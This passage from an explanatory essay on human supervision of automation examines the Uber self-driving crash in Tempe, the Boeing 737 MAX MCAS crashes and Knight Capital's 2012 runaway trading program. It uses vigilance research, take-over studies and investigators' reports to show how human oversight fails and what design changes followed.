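| From the alert to the operator's steering | 0.18 seconds | 3% |
| From the steering to the impact | 0.02 seconds | under 1% |

Interpretation took most of the time. The operator probably wasn't responding to the alert. She had looked up well before it sounded, and 0.18 seconds is too short for most people to hear a sound and turn a wheel.

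Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g. At that rate it could stop from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds and 21 metres. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react.

The NTSB's estimate looks cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact. At full speed, the SUV would have covered the 21-metre braking distance in 1.1 seconds, so a driver could have started braking about a second later than the NTSB allowed if the brakes had taken hold at once. But the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when a full stop was barely possible in theory and unlikely in practice.

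Braking at that moment could still have reduced the harm, but removing the suppression alone would not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With that limit in place, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and quadrupled the limit, changes that would have lowered the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

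The SUV also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software drove, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 cases the SUV slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

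Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and it specified pedestrian braking only up to 43 mph, about the SUV's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had switched off this automatic braking system, which could monitor the road without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

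### What the operator was watching

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used for logging events. But the tablet recorded no use at that time, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

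The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and she bears some responsibility for it. But Uber had made such behaviour likely and did little to detect it. She had supervised the same route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their occasional checks, usually prompted by a complaint, still found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, and the true number was probably higher.

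Research on monitoring offers two explanations for lapses like these. A vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch, even when they are trying. Automation complacency is failing to monitor a machine adequately because it usually works. The television show points to complacency more than to a vigilance decrement, because the operator had been looking down since early in the drive.

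### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Nir Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move round a plain white dial in equal steps, one each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

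Performance fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it fully. A telephone message after an hour, urging people to try harder, also improved it sharply. Telling people in advance to be especially alert at certain moments had no effect.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on teams under changing workloads, reports that accuracy falls by about 10% at first, then declines more gradually. Later studies found that most people's performance stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half the loss in the first 15. Observers also get slower, and in a car a slow detection can be as bad as a miss. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, cites an experiment in which detection times rose during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

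The clock test shows how attention changes over time, but its 10% fall can't be used to estimate how often people supervising cars would miss a failure. Mackworth's observers had 36 signals an hour, whereas a supervisor of a good driving system may go many days without a dangerous failure, and people detect signals less accurately when they are rarer. On the other hand, a child stepping into the road is easier to see than a skipped step on a dial.

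The decline can also occur without a loss of alertness. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, in many experiments observers could still tell signals from non-signals but had raised their threshold for reporting one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Similarly, a supervisor on the road might see a dark shape ahead and give the software another second to deal with it. Some experiments with many displays found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

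### Why reliable automation is harder to watch

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known experiment on complacency, which the NTSB cites. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between correcting most faults and correcting little more than half.

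When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people detected only 33% of its failures, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, where people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very well in both conditions. Competition from other tasks therefore seems to matter as much as trust. The volunteers weren't professional pilots, and the automation failed far more often than any system fit for the road, so the exact percentages don't apply to driving.

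A more reliable system can be safer overall even if its supervisor becomes complacent. Suppose a driving system fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures. She misses one every 5,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable and she then catches only 30%, she misses one about every 14,300 hours. Missed failures are now nearly three times rarer, but a company that expected them to be ten times rarer has overestimated the share its supervisor catches.

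A person can also look at the road without following what is happening. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human error, defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. In an experiment she ran with Esin Kiris that year, people who had left navigation decisions to a fully automatic adviser understood the situation less well than people who had made the decisions themselves. They were also slower to decide when the adviser failed. At Tempe, someone who glanced up a second before impact would have had to perceive, understand and predict all at once.

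### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had explained how engineers end up giving people this job. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. They get less practice than before and then have to handle the hardest cases. Monitoring is the part of the job people do worst. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

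"Can't" is too strong a word for a test in which accuracy fell by about 10%. Accident reports are also one-sided, because they rarely include supervisors who braked in time. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks during automated drives, and evidently they or the software handled nearly all of these encounters safely.

Her next point is harder to answer. If people can't watch reliably, an automatic alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. In Tempe the alarm was part of the software that had mislabelled Herzberg, so it couldn't warn the operator of a danger the software hadn't recognised. Volvo's separate system could have given a warning, because it analysed the scene independently.

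### How long it takes to take over a car

Take-over time usually means the time from an alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first action on the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected average take-over times from 129 studies. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds across experimental conditions. At 45 mph, a car travels 54 metres in 2.7 seconds and 84 metres in 4.2 seconds, which is one standard deviation above the mean.

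Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device, and when they were doing a visual task. Drivers who had not yet experienced a take-over in the experiment were also slower. Drivers took over faster with a sound or vibration alert than with a visual alert or none. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

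The operator in Tempe was doing a visual task on a phone, but she had taken over from the system before. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that its self-driving system was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later, which is close to the mean takeover time in the studies. The alert before the collision sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Average takeover times don't show how many drivers respond too slowly to avoid a crash. In *Determinants of take-over time*, conditions with longer average times also had more variation, so a situation that slows most drivers a little may slow a few of them a lot. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used average times and that individuals could be much slower. A designer who allows every driver 2.7 seconds would leave many of them too little time.

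Martens and Zhang also point out that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still steer into a car she hasn't noticed. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steady their steering.

Bainbridge had seen something similar in industrial control rooms, where operators who were due to control a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must step in at once has very little information to act on. This matters less if the right response is nearly always to brake, as it was in Tempe, but a driver on a motorway with a lorry close behind has to know what is around her before she can choose safely.

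### What Uber changed, and how much it could help

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It fitted a camera system that chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact, leaving the operator between one and two seconds to look up, understand and brake, which would have been too little time for many people.

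The report to the supervisor is probably more useful than the chime. The operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a report then would have given a supervisor plenty of time to call her in. Correcting the operator's habits this way is slower, but it is more likely to work than trying to recover her attention within a second. The NTSB says the change "begins to address" the problem but gives no measurements of its effect.

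Evidence from ordinary drivers is mixed. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. They set off nearly 4,000 attention warnings and usually responded in about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. The warnings clearly changed what drivers did with their hands, but the responses were weaker evidence of attention, because Autopilot checked for pressure on the wheel, which a driver can apply while thinking about something else. A camera that tracks the eyes gives better evidence, but it can't show whether the driver understands what she sees.

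Uber also went back to two people per car. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number to one, when GM's Cruise was still using two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber said at the time that a new tablet had made logging events simple enough for one person, and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB argues that a second person can spot hazards and remind the first of her duties. That is plausible, and a colleague's presence might have discouraged the operator from streaming a television show. But nobody has tested how much a second person reduces misses, and under the earlier two-person arrangement, the second operator spent much of the time looking at a laptop. The new rules required the person in the passenger seat to watch the road too.

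Shorter shifts have the clearest laboratory support, since a break completely restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half continuous hours. When testing resumed, it limited people to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. That should reduce fatigue, but the performance of Mackworth's observers fell after half an hour. The Tempe crash happened about 45 minutes into the operator's driving that evening, so neither rule would have given her a break before it.

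The changes that depend least on human attention look the most promising. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, let its own software brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe, and stopped discarding a pedestrian's tracking history when the software reclassified her. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence about future crashes, because Uber had just redesigned the software to avoid this one. Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. At the lower speed, the SUV can stop in about a third of the distance, which gives both the software and the person more time before a crash becomes unavoidable.

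### Supervised driving in 2025 and 2026

Uber's operator had three weeks of training, including practice with motorised dummies that moved into her path. Carmakers now expect customers to do the same job with no training. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle most of a journey on ordinary streets, but the driver has to watch throughout and take over if it errs. In 2024 the IIHS assessed how well the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems from several carmakers monitored drivers and regained their attention, and rated 11 of them poor.

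In October 2025 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. It had more than 50 reports of Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws, including by running red lights. The regulator set out to examine whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond. The reports show that supervision sometimes fails, but not how often, because nobody files a report when a driver brakes in time.

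Robotaxi companies have also used paid monitors. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. The monitor could order the car to stop but couldn't easily reach the steering wheel or brake pedal, and so had less control than Uber's operator did in Tempe. Tesla reported several crashes to NHTSA that year but withheld the descriptions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the monitors had seen the danger or tried to stop the car.

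In January 2026, Tesla started offering some rides in Austin without a human monitor in the car. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had done so for years, with remote staff who advise cars that request help.

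## The Boeing 737 MAX and correction without a diagnosis

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was looking away when she needed to intervene, the captain of Lion Air flight 610 was paying attention, and he corrected the same fault more than twenty times. On 29 October 2018 his aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading.

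KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the Lion Air crash from the flight recorders and the maintenance log.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing named the software the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why the aircraft had it. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall and lose lift. MCAS pushed the nose down to counter the engines' effect.

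It did this by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt it, using thumb switches on the control wheel, so that the aircraft holds its path without their pushing or pulling on the control column. This balancing is called trim. The cockpit scale has one unit per degree, and a lower number means more nose-down.

MCAS ran only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The 737 MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

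When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches, which also reset the software. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to restore the trim completely before each reset. But correcting the trim could not change the reading from a sensor stuck at a high value, so every correction started a new five-second countdown.

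Flight 610's recorder shows the cycle. MCAS trimmed nose-down for six seconds at 6:25:40 a.m. The captain held his switch for seven seconds, pressed it for one more, and let go at about 6:25:55. MCAS started again at 6:26:00.

Pulling back on the column normally blocks nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this block was disabled whenever MCAS was running, because MCAS had to trim the nose down even while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still cut the power to the trim motor with switches beside the throttles, then turn the trim wheel by hand. Neither the flight manual nor the training material mentioned MCAS.

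### A new sensor with a silent defect

The trouble began on 26 October with a different fault. The captain's display sometimes lost its speed and altitude readings and showed warning flags instead. Engineers in two cities reset circuit breakers, cleared the messages and ran self-tests, which passed, but the flags came back.

On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Later tests showed that the old sensor was faulty, with a break in its wiring that came and went with temperature. But the replacement, which a company in Florida had repaired, read 21 degrees too high.

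This made the aircraft more dangerous. The old sensor's signal sometimes failed outright, which the aircraft's computers could detect and flag. The new sensor's signal was intact but carried the wrong value, which the same monitoring couldn't detect.

The installation test should have caught it. The recommended test equipment wasn't available in Denpasar, so the engineer used a permitted alternative, which was to move the sensor's vane to three positions and check the value a computer showed for each. The engineer recorded none of the values, and Lion Air returned the aircraft to service that evening. The engineer later gave investigators photographs, but some showed a different aircraft, and one that was supposed to show the cockpit after the repair was taken before the part had arrived. KNKT could not confirm the new sensor's accuracy from any record of the test.

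### The crew that landed safely

The aircraft's next flight was from Denpasar to Jakarta. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on and ran until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain decided that his own display was wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold.

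After three nose-down movements that nobody had commanded, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the trim motor runs by itself. He cut power to the motor more than two minutes after making an urgency call to air traffic control.

A few minutes later he turned the power back on, and the nose-down movement returned almost at once. He cut it off again and flew on with manual trim. The movement stopped each time he cut the power, and returned when he restored it, which was strong evidence that the automatic trim was responsible. But this didn't show why the trim was running, and the captain suspected the mismatch between the two speed readings.

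He continued to Jakarta because he could control the aircraft and none of his three checklists included an instruction to land. KNKT calls this highly unusual. Boeing had records of 30 flights with an active stick shaker between 2001 and 2018, and 24 of them turned back or diverted. Turning back would have returned the aircraft to the engineers who had just fitted the sensor.

### What the log left out

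| Observer | What they saw | What they reported | What they corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain of the Denpasar flight | Speed and altitude readings that disagreed, a warning light for the elevator's feel system, the stick shaker, and trim running nose-down | In the log, only the two disagreements and the light | Cut off the trim motor, then restored it after landing |
| Engineer in Jakarta | The three log entries | Tests passed | Flushed an air-data unit and cleaned a connector |
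| Airline's safety department | The captain's electronic report, which added that the trim had run "to the wrong direction" | Acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning | Nothing before the crash |

The engineer's repairs matched the log entries but could not have fixed the aircraft. KNKT concluded that only the procedure for when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree would have solved the problem.

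The cockpit should have displayed an alert naming that disagreement, since the two sensors were 21 degrees apart and the threshold was 10. But because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional gauge, which only about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020. The captain therefore never saw the most useful symptom and couldn't report it.

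He noticed the stick shaker but left it out of his report because he thought it was a result of the faults he had listed. He was close to right, since the sensor caused both the stick shaker and those faults. But by letting his interpretation decide what to report, he left out evidence that pointed to the sensor. He also left out the runaway trim and the switches that had stopped it, which the next crew needed to know about even if the engineers never found the cause.

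There was plenty of time for a phone call or a better log entry, since more than seven hours passed between the landing and the next take-off. The only written mention of the trim problem went to the safety department, which acknowledged it about two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

A fuller log might not have saved flight 610. The cockpit recording contains no pre-departure discussion of the problems in the log. But an entry describing runaway trim and the use of the cut-out switches would have been harder to overlook than one about a warning light.

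### Flight 610

The stick shaker started again as the nose lifted off the runway. Within a minute, the crew got warnings that the speeds and then the altitudes on their two displays disagreed. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer, who was also handling the radio, couldn't find the checklist at first and didn't start reading it until three minutes and 40 seconds later.

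MCAS first acted at 6:22:33, when the flaps finished retracting. In ten seconds the trim went from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain asked for the flaps again, and they stayed out for almost two minutes. The automatic trim movements soon shortened to one or two seconds. Extending the flaps had worked as a remedy, though the captain apparently didn't know it. The crew then retracted the flaps, and the recorder picked up no discussion of the decision.

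KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations in just over five minutes from 6:25:27, about one every 15 seconds. The captain responded to each with nose-up trim and kept the aircraft close to 5,000 feet for most of that time. He also called for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger and asked someone to "look what happened". At 6:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over.

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for a short briefing on the state of the aircraft at each handover. KNKT's timeline records no such briefing and no mention of the trim. The first officer had spent the previous minutes reading a checklist for a different problem. When he took control, the trim was at 5.4 units, a normal position.

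| MCAS starts | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Trim afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | Not stated |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 units | 29 kg |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 37 kg |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | About 0.3 units | 42 kg |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | | |

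In the first four activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten. He was pulling harder than the 34 kg that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull, but pulling couldn't stop the stabilizer. He said that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitude, replied that it was OK. The recording ended a minute after the first officer said "I have control".

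When the captain felt the nose drop, he could quickly correct it by applying trim. Each time, he felt the aircraft recover, which confirmed that the correction had worked. But he could not tell from this that a sensor was wrong or that his switch was restarting the software. He was treating the symptom, and each success made it less urgent to look for another correction.

The captain's repeated successes showed only that the correction worked while he was flying, and the other pilot then took the controls. By then the captain knew how much trim the aircraft needed, but neither pilot had identified the cause. If the captain had, he could have explained the remedy in one sentence or used the cut-out switches himself.

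### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had to work out how dangerous an unwanted MCAS activation would be. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, take immediate action to relieve the force on the column, and follow memorised emergency steps. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing's assessment included a runaway lasting three seconds. At the rate recorded on flight 610, MCAS would move the stabilizer by only about 0.7 degrees in that time. Average takeover times in driving studies are also around three seconds, but those drivers usually know they have to steer or brake. A pilot who feels the nose drop has to work out which of several emergencies is happening.

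Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", the highest of four. The rating determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. In 2012, when Boeing made its first assessment, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low speeds to 2.5 degrees and, after further simulator tests and analysis, left the rating unchanged.

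In the tests, Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and feel the column grow heavy, and they could recover with the column alone. But Boeing didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the stick shaker didn't go off and the pilots got no warnings about speed or altitude.

The NTSB criticised this omission. The tests showed that pilots could counter the movement once they recognised it, but not whether they would recognise it among competing alarms. On the three real flights, the crews responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

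Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer. On flight 610 the movement stopped whenever the captain pressed his switch, so it looked less like a runaway. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately, so it didn't limit the total movement when MCAS activated repeatedly.

The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, done years before the MAX, which found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond, and that cockpit systems show pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound together.

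### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual, giving pilots information that the flight's crew had lacked. The new text described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do, including repeated nose-down trim. If this happened, pilots were to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure, cut off the trim motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

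Four months later, shortly after flight 302 took off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. The stick shaker came on, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and used them.

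The pilots had used the remedy in the directive, which stopped the stabilizer where it was but didn't return the aircraft to trim. The switches also cut off the pilots' electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column while they tried to trim by hand. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the manual trim was not working.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric switches, a sign that the trim motor had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The switches were the crew's quickest means of correction, but to use them the crew had to restore power to the system that was causing the problem.

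The new information had changed what the crew did. They used the right switches after two activations, whereas the captain of flight 610 had countered more than twenty without using them. But they needed to restore the trim fully before cutting the power with those switches, and they had to work this out by hand and by feel while the stick shaker was running.

### Could trained crews have stopped it?

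The Denpasar crew are the best evidence that pilots could correct the problem without diagnosing the fault. They flew the same aircraft as flight 610, with the same false reading and no knowledge of MCAS, and stopped it with a procedure that pilots already had to memorise. The captain of flight 610 had the switches used in that procedure within reach for nine minutes. In a 2016 assessment, Lion Air's assessors noted that his first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, though they rated him satisfactory overall.

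US investigators made a similar point about flight 302. The Ethiopian final report focused solely on MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, and the NTSB (2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The objection is fair, because investigators who leave out the crew's decisions can't tell which training would help the next crew.

But the Denpasar crew had the advantage of a third pilot watching, and their captain knew about the new sensor, which KNKT thought "may have helped", FlightGlobal reports. Even so, they needed three activations to recognise the problem. They showed that recovery was possible, but Boeing had assumed more than that.

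Pilots also vary in how well they handle warnings. The Daily Herald quotes Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, as saying that some remain focused under almost unlimited warnings. Airlines can't put such a pilot on every flight. Of the three crews who faced a false reading with MCAS active, one landed safely. Three flights are too few to give a rate, but an aircraft that depends on pilots to prevent a catastrophe needs a far better record.

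The NTSB's 2019 report doesn't settle how much the crews were to blame. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Antara reports that KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said the Lion Air crash might not have happened if any one of nine contributing factors had been absent. On that view, better flying, a proper sensor test or a fuller log might have saved the aircraft. The strongest case for redesign is that it protects the next crew even when flying, testing and logging all fail.

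### How the redesign changed the loop

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described software that activates MCAS only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, so the second sensor provides an independent check before MCAS acts. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on flight 302, so under the new software MCAS would not have moved the stabilizer. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but the software can keep MCAS off without identifying the faulty sensor.

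If a false reading still gets through, MCAS now activates only once. A pilot who reverses the movement doesn't have to do it again, because releasing the switch no longer starts a countdown to another activation. Boeing also capped the movement so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes limit the harm an error can do and give pilots more time to correct it before recovery becomes impossible, without requiring them to react faster.

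Boeing claimed that the changes would prevent these flight-control conditions "from ever happening again", but this is a manufacturer's forecast and covers only MCAS. The NTSB was also concerned about untested assumptions in other aircraft, and it asked the FAA to have their manufacturers check those assumptions too.

KNKT reports that Boeing also promised to correct the missing sensor-disagreement alert before the MAX returned to service, which would help crews and engineers identify the cause. The changes to MCAS don't silence the stick shaker, which a separate computer controls. Pilots with a bad sensor would still have to work out which instruments to trust, but the aircraft should stay in trim meanwhile.

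## Knight Capital, the flash crash and errors faster than people

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, kept trading while staff looked for the cause of the fault. About 45 minutes of unwanted trades cost the firm more than $460 million. The crew that landed the faulty 737 MAX in Jakarta, by contrast, cut the power to the trim motor without knowing why it was running.

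The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong step by step. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part.

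The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but it started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier stage of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If called again, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

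Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The eighth server showed no sign of trouble until flagged orders arrived.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS processed some orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the 9:30 opening, about one every 55 seconds. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The word "disabled" may also have reassured anyone who didn't know that no order should have called Power Peg. But staff had almost an hour and a half before the main harm began, enough time to compare the code on eight servers.

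### What each minute cost

After the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order. The rates below are averages over 45 minutes.

| | Total | Per second | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 1,480 | 89,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 | 8.8 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $170,000 | $10.2 million |

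The longer a loop takes to correct a fault, the more harm the fault does. If losses built up steadily, a loop that corrected the fault within one minute would have cut Knight's loss by about $450 million, or 98%, to about $10 million. The first minute may have cost less than the average minute, because large holdings usually cost more per share to sell and the fault later spread to more servers.

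When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account that temporarily held several kinds of trades, including ones that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Because the account had several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the account's limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

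The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. If they had all built up in that account at that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

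Knight had the evidence it needed to stop the trades. Another part of its order system had already registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to SMARS.

### A correction that made things worse

In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was reasonable because the latest change to a system is often what broke it, and reverting to the previous version is usually safe. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving.

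| | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | New code, orders handled correctly | Power Peg, orders repeated without end |
| After the removal | Power Peg, orders repeated without end | Power Peg, orders repeated without end |

If SMARS spread flagged orders evenly across the servers, the share it mishandled rose from one in eight to every flagged order. To restore the previous day's conditions, the staff would also have had to stop accepting flagged orders.

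A comparison of the orders entering and leaving each server would have pointed to the eighth server. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared SMARS's output with its input. Without one, the staff had to infer the cause from a total that was consistent with a fault in the new code.

### Stopping and repairing

Knight's staff tried to repair their system when they had only enough evidence to stop it. An operator can stop a system's harmful actions with just a sign that something is wrong and a switch that works. To repair the system so that it can run safely again, she needs to diagnose the cause correctly, find a remedy that removes it, and check that the remedy worked.

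A mistaken stop also tends to do less harm than a mistaken repair, because it interrupts good work, while a mistaken repair can spread the fault, as it did here. Suppose that disconnecting SMARS for half an hour would have cost Knight $3 million in lost business. Half an hour of the fault cost about $300 million. On those figures, disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above about 1%, and the mass of unexplained shares at the opening indicated a much higher chance than that.

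Knight had given its staff no procedure for such an emergency. The SEC concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This seems right, since someone weighing lost customers against an unexplained total will want a few more minutes to look, and each minute cost Knight about $10 million.

Stopping an autonomous system doesn't undo what it has already done. When SMARS stopped, Knight still held unwanted positions in 154 stocks, and its final loss came from getting out of them. Its orders had also moved the prices at which other investors bought and sold. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

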